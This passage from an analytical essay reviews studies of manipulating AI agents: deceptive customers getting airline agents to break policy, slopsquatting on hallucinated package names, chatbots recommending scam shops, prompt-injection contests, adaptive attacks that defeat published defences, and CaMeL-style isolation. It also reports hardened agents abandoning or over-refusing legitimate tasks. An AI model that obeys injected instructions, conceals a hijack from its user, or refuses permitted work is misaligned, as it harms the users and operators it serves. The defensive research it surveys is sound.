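These three cases don't allow a comparison between someone who just asks and someone who deceives. Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025) made that comparison under controlled conditions in *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*. They started from τ-bench, the simulated customer service that Rabanser and colleagues also used. Among its 50 airline tasks, they found 20 in which the customer wants something the airline's policy forbids, such as cancelling a ticket that does not allow cancellation. They counted a success only if the agent carried out the forbidden action, not if it became confused and did something else.

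A language model played several kinds of customer. The plain customer made the forbidden request without any strategy, another kept repeating it, and a third appealed to the agent's sympathy. The most elaborate attacker first had other models read the airline's policy, pick out the relevant rules, plan a false story and list the facts to leave out. For example, it might claim to have bought insurance and avoid mentioning that it had just changed its plans. Each customer tried each task four times. The table gives the results when GPT-4o, a 2024 model, played both the agent and the customer.

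| Customer's approach | Attempts that succeeded | Tasks with at least one success in four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 42.5% | 12 of 20 |
| Well-known general jailbreak | 35.0% | 10 of 20 |
| Insistence | 47.5% | 13 of 20 |
| Instructions meant to override the agent's own | 47.5% | 14 of 20 |
| Emotional appeals | 50.0% | 13 of 20 |
| Planned deception | 70.0% | 17 of 20 |

The plain request worked remarkably well. It succeeded more often than the general jailbreak, although with only 80 attempts for each approach the difference may be chance. Insisting on the request added little. An airline using this agent would have had a serious problem even if no customer lied.

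The plain customer's successes were also concentrated in certain tasks. It succeeded at least once in only 12 of the 20 tasks, whereas a 42.5 percent success rate would have produced at least one success in about 18 if every task had been equally vulnerable. In those 12 tasks, it succeeded on 71 percent of attempts. A customer with the right kind of forbidden request therefore needed hardly any persistence.

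The totals also allow an estimate of how often deception succeeded on tasks where the agent was already prone to error. Deception worked in 17 of the 20 tasks and plain requests in 12, so both must have worked in between 9 and 12. This means that in more than half of the tasks where deception worked, the agent would sometimes have given in to a customer who simply asked. In the other five to eight, the agent refused four plain requests but gave in to a lie. A fifth plain request might have changed that count, but the gap is large enough to suggest that deception causes new errors as well as exploiting those the agent already makes.

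Knowledge of the rules mattered a good deal. When Nakash and colleagues removed the component that analysed the policy, the success rate fell from 70 to 55 percent. When they removed the component that planned the false story, the rate fell to about 47 percent, close to the rate for a plain request. Many companies publish their refund and cancellation rules, so a real customer could prepare in much the same way.

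The shop tasks gave a very different result. The researchers added one rule, that the agent must verify a customer's identity before taking a sensitive action. Plain requests never got GPT-4o to break it in 120 attempts, and planned deception succeeded in 2.5 percent of attempts. Nakash and colleagues present this as agents failing even a simple policy. That description fits Qwen2.5, an open model that broke the rule at least once in 14 of the 30 tasks, much better than GPT-4o, which did so in two. The airline's rules required the agent to weigh a passenger's story, while the shop's rule required it only to check whether a step had taken place. This may explain most of the difference, although the two sets of tasks also differed in other ways.

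Telling the agents that the policy outranked the user's wishes helped little. Reminding them of the relevant rules before every reply worked best. Even so, across the five agent models tested, planned deception succeeded at least once in four attempts on more than 80 percent of the airline tasks.

These results come from simulations with models that are now old. The deceptive customer had the full policy but could not revise its story between attempts, as a person would. Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models break τ-bench's rules much less often, so the 42.5 percent for plain requests has probably fallen a long way. It is less clear how much this protects against a prepared liar, because the deceptive customer succeeded on some tasks where plain requests never did.

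### Package names that models invent

A criminal can also profit from a model's errors without talking to it. Programmers install packages of ready-made code from public registries, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, using a short command that contains the package's name. Language models that write code often supply that name, and sometimes the package they name does not exist.

The installation then normally fails, and the programmer looks for the right package. But anyone with an email address can register an unused name, and neither registry reviews a first upload. If an attacker has already registered the invented name and put malicious code under it, the command succeeds and the code runs on the programmer's computer. This attack is called "slopsquatting". It works even though the programmer is honest, the model has followed its user's instructions throughout, and the attacker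 has sent the model nothing.

*We Have a Package for You!*, published by Joseph Spracklen and colleagues in 2025, was the first large measurement of how often models invent package names. The researchers had 16 models generate 576,000 pieces of code. On average, 5.2 percent of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7 percent for open models. In total, the models invented 205,474 different names. The researchers then took 500 prompts that had led to an invented name and ran each ten more times. The same name came back in all ten runs for 43 percent of the prompts and in none for 39 percent.

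For this attack, whether invented names repeat matters more than the error rate. Suppose a coding tool answers a million requests a month and names a nonexistent package in 4 percent of them. If every invented name were new, an attacker would have no way of choosing one to register and would probably catch nobody. If, at the same error rate, one particular name turned up in one answer out of every 10,000, whoever registered it could catch as many as 100 programmers a month. *PackMonitor* (2026) points out that attackers can find the repeated names by sampling popular models on a large scale and collecting the most frequent inventions.

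Random sampling explains only a small part of the problem. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some very small, and found that 24.7 percent of the Python packages they named did not exist. When the models always chose the most likely next token, the figure was still 19.3 percent. These remaining errors are nearly deterministic, so people who ask the same question will tend to get the same false name. Letting the models retrieve relevant information before answering reduced the rate to 11.5 percent.

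Larger models invent fewer packages, but the best models' rates have barely improved. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the prompts from Spracklen and colleagues to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek in April 2026. Depending on the model, 3.6 to 5.0 percent of the packages named did not exist. The lowest rate in the earlier study, from a 2024 model, was also 3.6 percent. DeepSeek V3.2, the open model in the new group, did about as well as the commercial models. The true rates might be somewhat higher, since the prompts had been public since January 2025 and the models may have seen them in training.

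Churilov also found 104 names that all five models invented. They were under 5 percent of the 2,282 invented names but accounted for 2,699 of the 6,363 false mentions, or 42 percent. Each appeared 26 times on average, and the other names averaged fewer than two mentions. Part of that gap follows from the definition, because a name needs at least five mentions to enter the group. Still, an attacker who registered one of these names could reach customers of several companies at once, and an improvement by any one developer would leave the others' customers exposed.

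Not every such name is available. PyPI prohibits some names and treats certain spellings as identical. It judged that outsiders could register 41 of the names on an earlier version of Churilov's list, and the security company Socket put the number for npm at 12. That still leaves about 50 names. Churilov estimates that a survey of this size costs about $1,160 in fees to the model providers.

This is the clearest case for the view that manipulation exploits ordinary errors. A model that never invented package names would give attackers nothing to register, and it would also be more useful to programmers who face no attacker. Making the model more reliable in this way would therefore also make it more secure. That was not true of the British bank, whose cash machines worked perfectly for both honest customers and thieves.

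An ordinary software check gives limited protection against invented package names. A coding tool can check the registry for a package before installing it, but this misses the dangerous names, which are the ones somebody has registered. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, tested models that run on a programmer's own computer and found that half of the names their system flagged as false already existed on PyPI as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. An existence check would have let all of these through. Raj and Sahu therefore added a second program that assesses a package by its name and registry record, but its judgments are also probabilistic.

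### How often attackers register the names

If repeatable errors attract attackers, criminals should by now be registering many of these names. Churilov could test this because the list of names that all five models invented was public by mistake from April 30 to November 7, 2026. By the end of that period, 25 of the 2,282 invented names, or about 1 percent, had been registered. The rate was practically the same for names on the public list (1 of 104) as for the rest (24 of 2,178).

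The most repeatable names, which ought to be the most valuable, drew no more interest than the others, even though a list of them was freely available. This may be because only about half of them were open to outsiders, or because few people saw the list; the public archive recorded just 20 downloads. The sample was also too small to detect less than a roughly tenfold increase. Still, criminals do not appear to be competing for every predictable mistake.

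One of the 25 names held malware, which npm later removed. Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others, and researchers sometimes register such names to keep criminals from using them. At least 23 other names that the models suggested had previously hosted malware, and the models still recommended them after the registries removed it. None of these figures shows that a programmer installed malicious code because a model suggested it, so the loss so far is unknown.

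### Fake shops and false login pages

Shoppers face a similar risk with web addresses. In September 2026, Podqi, a company that protects brands against counterfeits, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity the same questions about 151 brands. Any customer might ask these questions, such as where to buy a brand or which regional websites it has. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) summarises the results, which The Verge first reported. Risky sites appeared in 15 percent of Perplexity's answers, 8 percent of ChatGPT's and 4 percent of Gemini's.

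Those percentages include answers that warned the shopper about the site. Antipov (2026) reports in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* that about 9 percent of the 6,795 answers contained a risky site. Of those, 57 percent recommended the site, 34 percent mentioned it without comment and 9 percent advised against it, so roughly one answer in twenty recommended a shop that Podqi considered risky. Podqi sells protection against such shops, which gives it a reason to define the category broadly. It counted abandoned addresses and sellers of suspected counterfeits as well as sites that impersonated a brand.

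The errors followed predictable patterns. Questions about regional shops and international delivery led to risky addresses 16 percent of the time, and errors affected well-known brands about half as often as small ones. Sometimes the chatbots invented a regional shop for a brand that had none. Perplexity described an unrelated site as the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and vouched for its goods. Anyone can buy an invented or abandoned address and open a shop there, so it gives a criminal the same opportunity as an invented package name.

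There is some evidence that criminals have begun to exploit chatbots' ordinary errors. In 2025, Netcraft, a company that tracks online fraud, asked chatbots for the login pages of well-known companies. Most of the wrong addresses it received belonged to nobody, but Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* describes one live fake. When a user whose bookmark had stopped working asked Perplexity for the login page of the bank Wells Fargo, Perplexity recommended an imitation on a free hosting service. Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* reports that in a June 2026 test of nearly 3,000 queries, wrong links were leading to live sites that attackers controlled. One would expect this change if ordinary errors attract exploitation, but the two tests may not be directly comparable, and Netcraft sells protection against this kind of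 fraud.

A chatbot that searches the web can find a fake shop through ordinary error, but also because someone designed the page for chatbots to find. Netcraft cites research at Fudan University in which AI search engines filtered out 99.78 percent of traditional search spam, while pages written for AI retrieval doubled the rate at which manipulated content reached the answers. Landymore mentions a BBC journalist who got ChatGPT to tell other people that he was a champion hot-dog eater, a claim he had made up. Podqi's figures do not separate the shops that a chatbot found by mistake from those whose owners had designed pages for it to find.

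The share of answers with risky sites fell from 12 to 7 percent between Podqi's two rounds of questions in the same month. Google and OpenAI said they were continuing to improve their defences. Perplexity pointed to its good results in independent tests and conceded that no service is perfectly accurate. Removing a site can work quickly once somebody reports it, but it doesn't stop another from appearing at a new address. In June 2026, cloned shops of the British retailers Russell & Bromley and Dunelm appeared in ChatGPT's search results, and OpenAI told Retail Gazette that it had deleted them from its index (*Scam warning as fake retailer websites appearing in ChatGPT search results*).

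Podqi wrote its own questions and did not follow any shoppers, so its test doesn't measure how many people clicked or paid. At least one shopper, a journalist for Tom's Guide, used ChatGPT to shop online, ordered from a fake store and never received the goods. The user bore that loss, whereas the operator bore the cost of the discounts at Anthropic's office shop. The company that ran the chatbot lost nothing on the sale and would not have known that its application had made a mistake unless the customer complained.

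## Whether more reliable models are harder to manipulate

A criminal who registers a package name that models have invented profits only if models keep inventing it. If other attackers also depend on ordinary errors, they should have less success against models that make fewer of them. If manipulation is instead a separate security flaw, a model could get better at everything honest users ask of it and stay just as easy to hijack. In the 2024 AgentDojo test, more capable models were often easier to hijack, but developers have since released several generations of models and trained many of them to resist such attacks.

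### A public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. Gray Swan, the company behind the automated attacker Shade, ran the contest with a $40,000 prize pool. The UK AI Security Institute and several model developers supported it.

Each participant wrote text that an agent would find in an email, file or web page while it worked for someone else. In 18 of the 41 scenarios the agent used tools for tasks such as shopping or healthcare, in 15 it wrote code, and in eight it operated a graphical interface. In one scenario, a user asked for a summary of urgent messages, and the attacker controlled a marketing email in the same inbox. The attacker had to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the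 summary. In most scenarios an attempt counted as a success only if the agent's final reply gave the user no sign that anything had happened.

Participants succeeded against every model, with success rates per attempt ranging from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates exclude attacks that the agent's reply revealed, so agents obeyed the attacker more often than the rates show. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, took the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts. Despite the low rate for Opus 4.5, participants found at least one attack that worked against it in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. They found at least one against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

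The researchers compared these rates with scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, to see whether more capable models were harder to attack. Models with higher scores were attacked successfully slightly less often (a correlation of −0.31), but with so few models, a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance about 30 percent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both answered around 85 percent of the questions correctly, yet attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often. Within the Claude family, larger models resisted better, with attacks succeeding 1.3 percent of the time against Haiku 4.5, 1.0 percent against Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5 percent against Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues concluded that a model's family and training matter more than its capability.

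This is only an indirect test of the view that manipulation exploits ordinary errors, because a model can know a lot of physics and still handle bookings inconsistently. The comparison between families is also imperfect, because the organisers switched off written reasoning for most models but not for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 or Haiku 4.5. Special training did not guarantee a good result either. Meta had trained SecAlign-70B to resist prompt injection, but it belonged to a group of open models that were generally less robust than the Claude and GPT families.

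The researchers then ran 2,679 successful attacks against every model. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81 percent of the time on the other models, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, succeeded on Opus 4.5. One template, with only small changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. When the researchers repeated successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. The weaknesses left in a robust model are therefore hard to find, but an attacker who finds one can often reuse it on that model and on others.

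Unlike most real attackers, the participants could read the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. They did not study multi-turn attacks.

### A benchmark built from the contest

Gray Swan, government institutes and several developers later gave participants 28 new scenarios in which a successful attack does irreversible harm, such as leaking or deleting data or making an unwanted payment. They kept 1,130 attacks that worked on many models. Developers can now run these attacks on any new model to estimate how likely an attacker is to succeed within a given number of attempts.

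Anthropic published such a comparison with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. Single attempts succeeded 0.2 percent of the time against Opus 5, 0.5 percent against its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and 3.1 percent against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The table shows the chance of at least one success in fifteen attempts.

| Model | Chance of a success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
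| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

An attacker therefore had a better chance with one attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol than with fifteen against Opus 5.

Anthropic ran this comparison itself and published it when launching the model that won. It tested its own models without additional safeguards, but tested other companies' models through their public services, which may include safeguards. That difference could only have helped the competitors, so it doesn't explain Anthropic's lead. Familiarity with the attacks might explain some of it. After the earlier contest, the organisers gave developers the attacks on their own models to help improve those models, and a company that trained on these attacks would probably do better on a similar test. But the other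 developers involved received the same kind of data.

The results only partly fit the ordinary-error view. Among the three versions of GPT-5.6, the most capable one, Sol, was also the most robust. But Sol was hardly more robust than GPT-5.5, the model it replaced. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 rarely failed when attackers wrote to it directly in a chat but failed more often when the attack came through tools and outside content.

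This comparison predates Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, so the ranking may have changed since July.

### The same models in a browser

Anthropic also tested its models as agents in a web browser, where professional attackers had ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios. It ran the test once without safeguards and once with auto mode, which flags anything the agent has just read that looks like a planted instruction and separately blocks actions that look dangerous.

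| Model, with written reasoning | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios with a success, no safeguards | Scenarios with a success, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

Mythos 5 is a more capable model than Sonnet 5, yet without safeguards an attempt to manipulate it was about 32 times as likely to succeed. The same company built both models, and the attackers worked under the same rules, so this result is hard to reconcile with the idea that greater capability by itself makes a model resist manipulation.

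Mythos 5 did better than Sonnet 5, however, on the 28-scenario benchmark and when the agents operated a computer's graphical interface, where attackers succeeded in 0.82 percent of attempts against Mythos 5 and 2.25 percent against Sonnet 5. A model that is robust in one setting can therefore be weak in another. When it released Mythos 5, Anthropic pointed out that the model had the best result so far on a Gray Swan benchmark. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* instead emphasizes that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, and objects that Anthropic disclosed this beneath a reassuring headline. Both descriptions can be accurate because they refer to different tests, so an operator who builds a browser agent needs the browser figure.

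Written reasoning didn't consistently help either. With Opus 4.8, it raised the share of attack attempts that succeeded from 17.8 to 31.5 percent in the browser, but lowered it from 17.4 to 7.0 percent in coding.

Auto mode almost eliminated the differences between the models. Without it, attackers succeeded in nearly a third of attempts against Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. With it, they succeeded in only one scenario against Opus 4.8 and in none against Mythos 5. In this test, the choice of safeguards mattered more than the choice of model. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is still compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a weakness in up to about 2.3 percent of such scenarios. The results also depend on how hard the attackers tried to defeat the safeguards. Anthropic says they refined their attacks against the model, but does not say whether they did the same against auto mode.

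### Attackers who study the defence

An adaptive attacker studies the defence and revises the attack after each failure. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against such attacks. Most of these defences had near-zero attack success rates in their developers' own tests. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used several automated methods and an online contest with more than 500 participants. All the methods repeatedly propose an attack, see how well it works, and use the result to improve the next one.

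| Kind of defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording | Adds text to the prompt, for example to mark what the model should trust or to repeat the user's request | Above 95% |
| Training on attacks | Adjusts the model using examples of attacks | 96% to 100% |
| Filters | Classify text as safe or malicious | 71% for one filter, above 90% for the other three |
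| Hidden checks | Use a second task, unknown to the attacker, to see whether the text has diverted the model | Every case for one; 76% for the other, rising to 95% when the attacker knew how it worked |

These rates are the share of attacked cases in which the attacker eventually succeeded. They can't be compared with the 0.5 percent for Opus 4.5, which is the share of single attempts that succeeded.

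In earlier tests on AgentDojo's fixed set of attacks, two of the prompt-wording defences held the success rate to as little as 1 percent, and a version of Meta's SecAlign held it to 2 percent. Nasr and colleagues changed only the attacks and, on the same benchmark, raised the rate to more than 95 percent against the two prompt-wording defences and 96 percent against SecAlign.

A fixed test set is misleading because it contains attacks that somebody has already found, often against older models. Developers design their defences with these attacks in mind and may train on them, so a low attack success rate may mean only that the defence blocks familiar attacks. This is a smaller problem in most uses of machine learning, such as recognising speech or photos, because new inputs resemble old ones. An attacker, however, looks for inputs unlike any in the test. Nasr and colleagues found that defences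 with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

A strong automated attacker tests a model better than fixed attacks do, but it still misses some attacks that people find. In a selected group of scenarios, the fixed attacks never succeeded, the automated search succeeded in 69 percent, and the human participants between them succeeded in all. Scores can also change when the test changes. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that 200 attempts to hijack Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment had all failed. Five months later, Anthropic reported that Shade had succeeded in 7 percent of its coding attempts against Opus 4.8, a newer model. Nobody could have predicted this from the earlier result, whether the newer model was weaker or, as seems more likely, the attacks were stronger or the scenarios harder.

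The figures of 90 percent and more need some caution too. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. They attacked research prototypes and commercial filters, mostly one at a time, and they grant that filters remain useful against opportunists. A customer who wants a refund is unlikely to use a day of computing time to get one. Newer models also seem to resist attacks better, as Opus 5 did against Shade's coding attacks, although Shade had trained on earlier models.

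The results are strong evidence against judging a model's security by its ordinary performance. With each of these defences in place, the model did its job and resisted every known attack well, but most of the defences failed almost completely when someone deliberately tried to break them.

### Teaching a model whose instructions count

Developers can train a model to rank instructions by their source, an approach called the *instruction hierarchy*. The operator's system prompt normally comes first, then the user's messages, then whatever the model reads through its tools. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) defines the problem as deciding which instruction should prevail when sources of different priority conflict. Under this definition, prompt injections and jailbreaks can both count as failures to apply the ranking.

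Developers train a model on many examples of conflicting instructions to make it more likely to follow the higher-ranked source. In one example, the system prompt might restrict an assistant to questions about orders, while a web page it opens contains an instruction to email out the customer list. The model can't simply learn to ignore all lower-ranked sources, because a user may reasonably ask an agent to carry out the steps in a document. According to *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026), researchers showed in 2024 that training on artificial conflicts of this kind makes a model better at resolving them, and developers are still building new training sets, such as *IH-Challenge* (2026).

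This training treats manipulation as a kind of unreliability, since the model should apply the same ranking every time. But the ranking is still a learned tendency, and *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes it as brittle in recent tests of commercial models, which sometimes gave more weight to a user's request than to the system prompt above it. One reason may be the role confusion that Ye and colleagues found, since even a perfectly learned ranking fails if the model misidentifies the source of an instruction.

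OpenAI trained its open model GPT-OSS-20B to follow an instruction hierarchy. In an experiment from November 2026, an automated attacker with up to 248 attempts per task hijacked it in 37 of 40 tasks. The training was clearly not enough to stop the attacker, but nobody can tell how much it helped, because there is no version of the model without it for comparison.

### Whether stronger attacks make better training

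In *adversarial training*, the developer attacks the model, collects the attacks that work, and trains the model to complete the user's task in spite of them. *LocalAlign* (2026) points out that early versions used attacks written by hand or from templates, and did not search for the ones the particular model was most vulnerable to. Nasr and colleagues note that image classifiers gained real robustness only when researchers kept searching for new attacks during training, and then only against the kinds of attack they had searched for.

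*SecPO* (2026) applies that lesson to language models. At each step, one model proposes several attacks, the model being trained responds, and another model scores how well each attack worked. The highest-scoring attack then becomes the training example. Training a Llama model with eight billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) this way took 18 hours on 16 high-end processors, which most companies that train models could afford.

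He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *PIPETTE* that an attacker that succeeds more often does not always supply better training material. They used two existing automated attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-8B, on 560 training tasks. PISmith was more successful against both models. It broke into 69 percent of the tasks on Qwen3-4B and produced 7,132 working attacks, compared with 33 percent and 4,282 for RL-Hammer. Its lead on Llama-8B was much smaller.

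The researchers then trained each model on each collection in two ways. In *imitation*, the model learns to copy what it would have done without the attack. In *reinforcement learning*, it tries the task itself and receives a reward if it finishes the job without obeying the attacker. This gave four setups for comparing the two collections. The researchers then tried three unfamiliar attacks on 40 new tasks. The table gives the number of tasks in which the most successful attack worked.

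| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's larger collection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |

The larger collection of attacks gave the weaker defence in three of the four setups. However, the differences outside the first row are only one or two tasks and could easily be chance. The first row's difference of eight tasks is substantial, but it comes from one small model. The experiment shows that a larger collection doesn't guarantee a stronger defence, but it doesn't establish that a larger collection usually makes the defence worse.

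He and colleagues think the larger collection mostly repeated a few strategies in different words. An automated attacker is rewarded for succeeding, which gives it little incentive to find another strategy once one works. Training on thousands of variations may then fix a single weakness. To test this, they built a third attacker that earned an extra reward for successful attacks unlike its earlier ones. Models trained on its attacks did best in all four setups, losing between one and eight tasks out of 40. But this attacker also produced the largest collection for both models, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

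The full method, which also changes how the model learns from the attacks, worked on larger models. The strongest automated attacker hijacked Qwen3.6-27B in 28 of 40 tasks before training and 2 afterwards. For GPT-OSS-20B, the number fell from 37 to 4.

Nasr and colleagues would probably not accept this as proof of a robust defence, because the attacks involved no people and used a small model whose instructions were not written to defeat this particular training. The same attacker broke a version of SecAlign on Llama-8B in only five of 40 tasks, whereas Nasr and colleagues had succeeded in 96 percent of cases against that type of defence. Some of the difference may come from Llama-8B's inability to finish the attacker's task, but the gap still suggests that a stronger attacker would do better against the newly trained models too.

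### Agents that abandon honest tasks

A model can stop a jailbreak by refusing, because the request is harmful. Refusing is a poor response to an indirect prompt injection, because the user has asked for something legitimate and the agent usually needs the document that contains the attack. An agent asked to pay an invoice has to ignore a planted instruction in it and still read the amount due. If the agent stops instead, the attack success rate falls just as it would if the agent had paid the invoice correctly.

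Training a model to resist attacks can make it much worse at ordinary tasks, as experiments by He and colleagues show. Before any training, Llama-8B completed 39 of 97 tasks in which nobody attacked it. After imitation training on RL-Hammer's attacks, it completed 15, so its attack success rate in that setup was low partly because it had stopped doing most of its work. Reinforcement learning reduced the number less, to 29 with RL-Hammer's attacks and 25 with PISmith's. Qwen3-4B had completed 60 tasks before training and completed between one and twelve fewer afterward.

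Training that scores the whole task as a single pass or fail is part of the problem. An agent that ignores the attack but gives up early gets the same zero as one that obeys the attacker, so the agent may learn that stopping is as good as any other response when a document looks suspicious.

He and colleagues therefore added a score for each token the agent writes. They show the model the same situation with two hints, one telling it to ignore the planted text and the other telling it to obey. The score is the logarithm of P(token | ignore) / P(token | obey), so training encourages tokens that are more probable under the first hint and discourages those that are more probable under the second. A token used to read the amount from the invoice can then earn credit even if the agent later fails. The researchers also trained the agent to check, before acting, whether each planned action served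 the user's request.

With these changes, Qwen3-4B completed 63 of the 97 honest tasks and Llama-8B completed 40, slightly more than before any training. The gains are too small to mean much, but the earlier loss disappeared. Some loss remained when an attack was present. Under the most adaptive automated attacker, the share of user tasks that Qwen3.6-27B completed fell from 97.5 to 90 percent, and under another it fell to 87.5 percent.

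Filters can be more disruptive, because many of them discard a whole document if any part of it looks suspicious. Against one kind of attack, the filter PromptGuard reduced the success rate on Qwen3-4B from 46 percent to almost zero, but the agent completed only 16 percent of its users' tasks, compared with 32 percent without protection. Even when the filter prevents theft, an attacker can still stop the agent from working by sending it a suspicious email.

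Commercial models show a related problem. Anthropic acknowledged that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more legitimate ones. In Anthropic's later test of legitimate security-related coding requests, Sonnet 5 helped with 91.6 percent and Opus 4.8 with 99.8 percent. Opus 5 also helped with 99.8 percent, and it resisted prompt injection far better than Opus 4.8. So developers can evidently avoid much of this problem, but operators won't notice it from the attack success rate alone. A shop that switches to a hardened model should also count how many ordinary returns the assistant still completes.

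### General capability or targeted training

Most of the recent gains in resistance to manipulation seem to come from targeted training. The clearest evidence is an experiment by He and colleagues in which only the training changed. The training reduced successful attacks on Qwen3.6-27B from 28 tasks to two without making the model noticeably better at its job. It completed 90 of 97 honest tasks with the training and 91 without it.

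Among the models without this training, the least capable was also the hardest to hijack. Llama-8B completed 40 percent of honest tasks, and the strongest attacker hijacked it in seven of 40 attacked tasks. Qwen3.6-27B completed 94 percent of honest tasks, and the same attacker hijacked it in 28 of 40. As in AgentDojo, the weaker agent probably failed at many of the attacker's tasks too. Without this training, greater capability can therefore still make an agent more useful to an attacker.

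Browser attacks succeeded far less often against Opus 5 than against Opus 4.8, with the rate falling from 31.5 to 3.7 percent. Yet Anthropic found that Opus 5 invented facts slightly more often than Opus 4.8, although it was more accurate overall, and that it sometimes stated answers confidently when it was unsure.

Capability may still help where the training is similar. The larger models did better within the Claude 4.5 family and among the three versions of GPT-5.6. A model that is better at working out what its user wants should also be better at noticing when an action doesn't serve that purpose. But these comparisons don't establish that capability is the cause, since a developer may also put more safety training into its largest model. Mythos 5's poor result in the browser shows that any advantage from capability can disappear in a particular setting.

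The evidence suggests that honest customers' experience is a poor guide to how exposed an application is to prompt injection, and that reducing the mistakes those customers encounter is not a good way to make it safer. Obeying a stranger's email can still count as an error that training removes, but the ordinary-error view was most useful because it offered operators these two methods. The operator has to test the application against people who are trying to break it, in the setting where customers will use it.

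Protection that comes from training on attacks can also go out of date, because it depends on which attacks the developer has found. Google continually adds new protections to its office software, and *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes indirect prompt injection as "not the kind of technical problem you ‘solve’ and move on". A model that resisted every known attack at its release can become easier to hijack a few months later, even though it hasn't changed, once somebody finds an attack its developer missed.

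## Whether limits outside the model hold and what they cost

A limit enforced by ordinary software doesn't have to recognise an attack, so new attacks don't make it out of date. But it can also block legitimate requests, as a refund cap does when a customer is owed more than the cap. An agent that reads and sends email needs subtler limits. The best-studied design for such limits is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025.

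### How CaMeL works

CaMeL develops Willison's 2023 proposal to divide an agent's work between two language models. A *planning model* receives the user's request and writes a short program that calls the agent's tools. It never reads emails, web pages or other untrusted content. A *reading model* extracts information from that content but has no tools. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) describe this design and extend it in *CaMeLoT*.

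The *interpreter*, which is ordinary software, runs the program and stores each result as a variable. It labels every value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, it runs a *policy*, a function that checks the call and the labels on its inputs, then allows or denies the call.

Suppose a user asks an email agent to find Ravi's new address in the inbox and send him the budget. The planning model might write a program with these steps:

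1. Search the inbox for messages that mention Ravi's address.
2. Have the reading model extract an email address from those messages.
3. Fetch the budget.
4. Send the budget to that address.

One of the messages comes from a stranger and contains an instruction to forward the user's bank statement. In an ordinary agent, the model that reads the message also chooses the next tool call, so it may follow the instruction. In CaMeL, only the reading model sees the instruction, and it can't send anything. The program has no step that fetches a bank statement, so the interpreter never fetches one.

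The stranger could instead plant a false address for Ravi. If the reading model returns that address, the program will follow its plan and try to send the budget to the stranger. Separating the two models doesn't prevent this, but a policy can. The budget's labels show who may read it, and the interpreter can refuse to send it to anyone else.

Ravi's real new address also comes from an email and is not on the list of permitted readers, so the same policy blocks the legitimate request unless the user confirms the address.

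CaMeL also does little about false content. If the user had asked only for a summary of the inbox, a planted message could have made the summary wrong. The program would still have made exactly the calls the user wanted, so no policy on tool calls would have stopped it.

### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Even without any policies, separating the models prevents agents from completing some legitimate tasks. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* on systems in which one agent delegates work to others. Across five models, CaMeL reduced the share of 112 industrial equipment management tasks that agents completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

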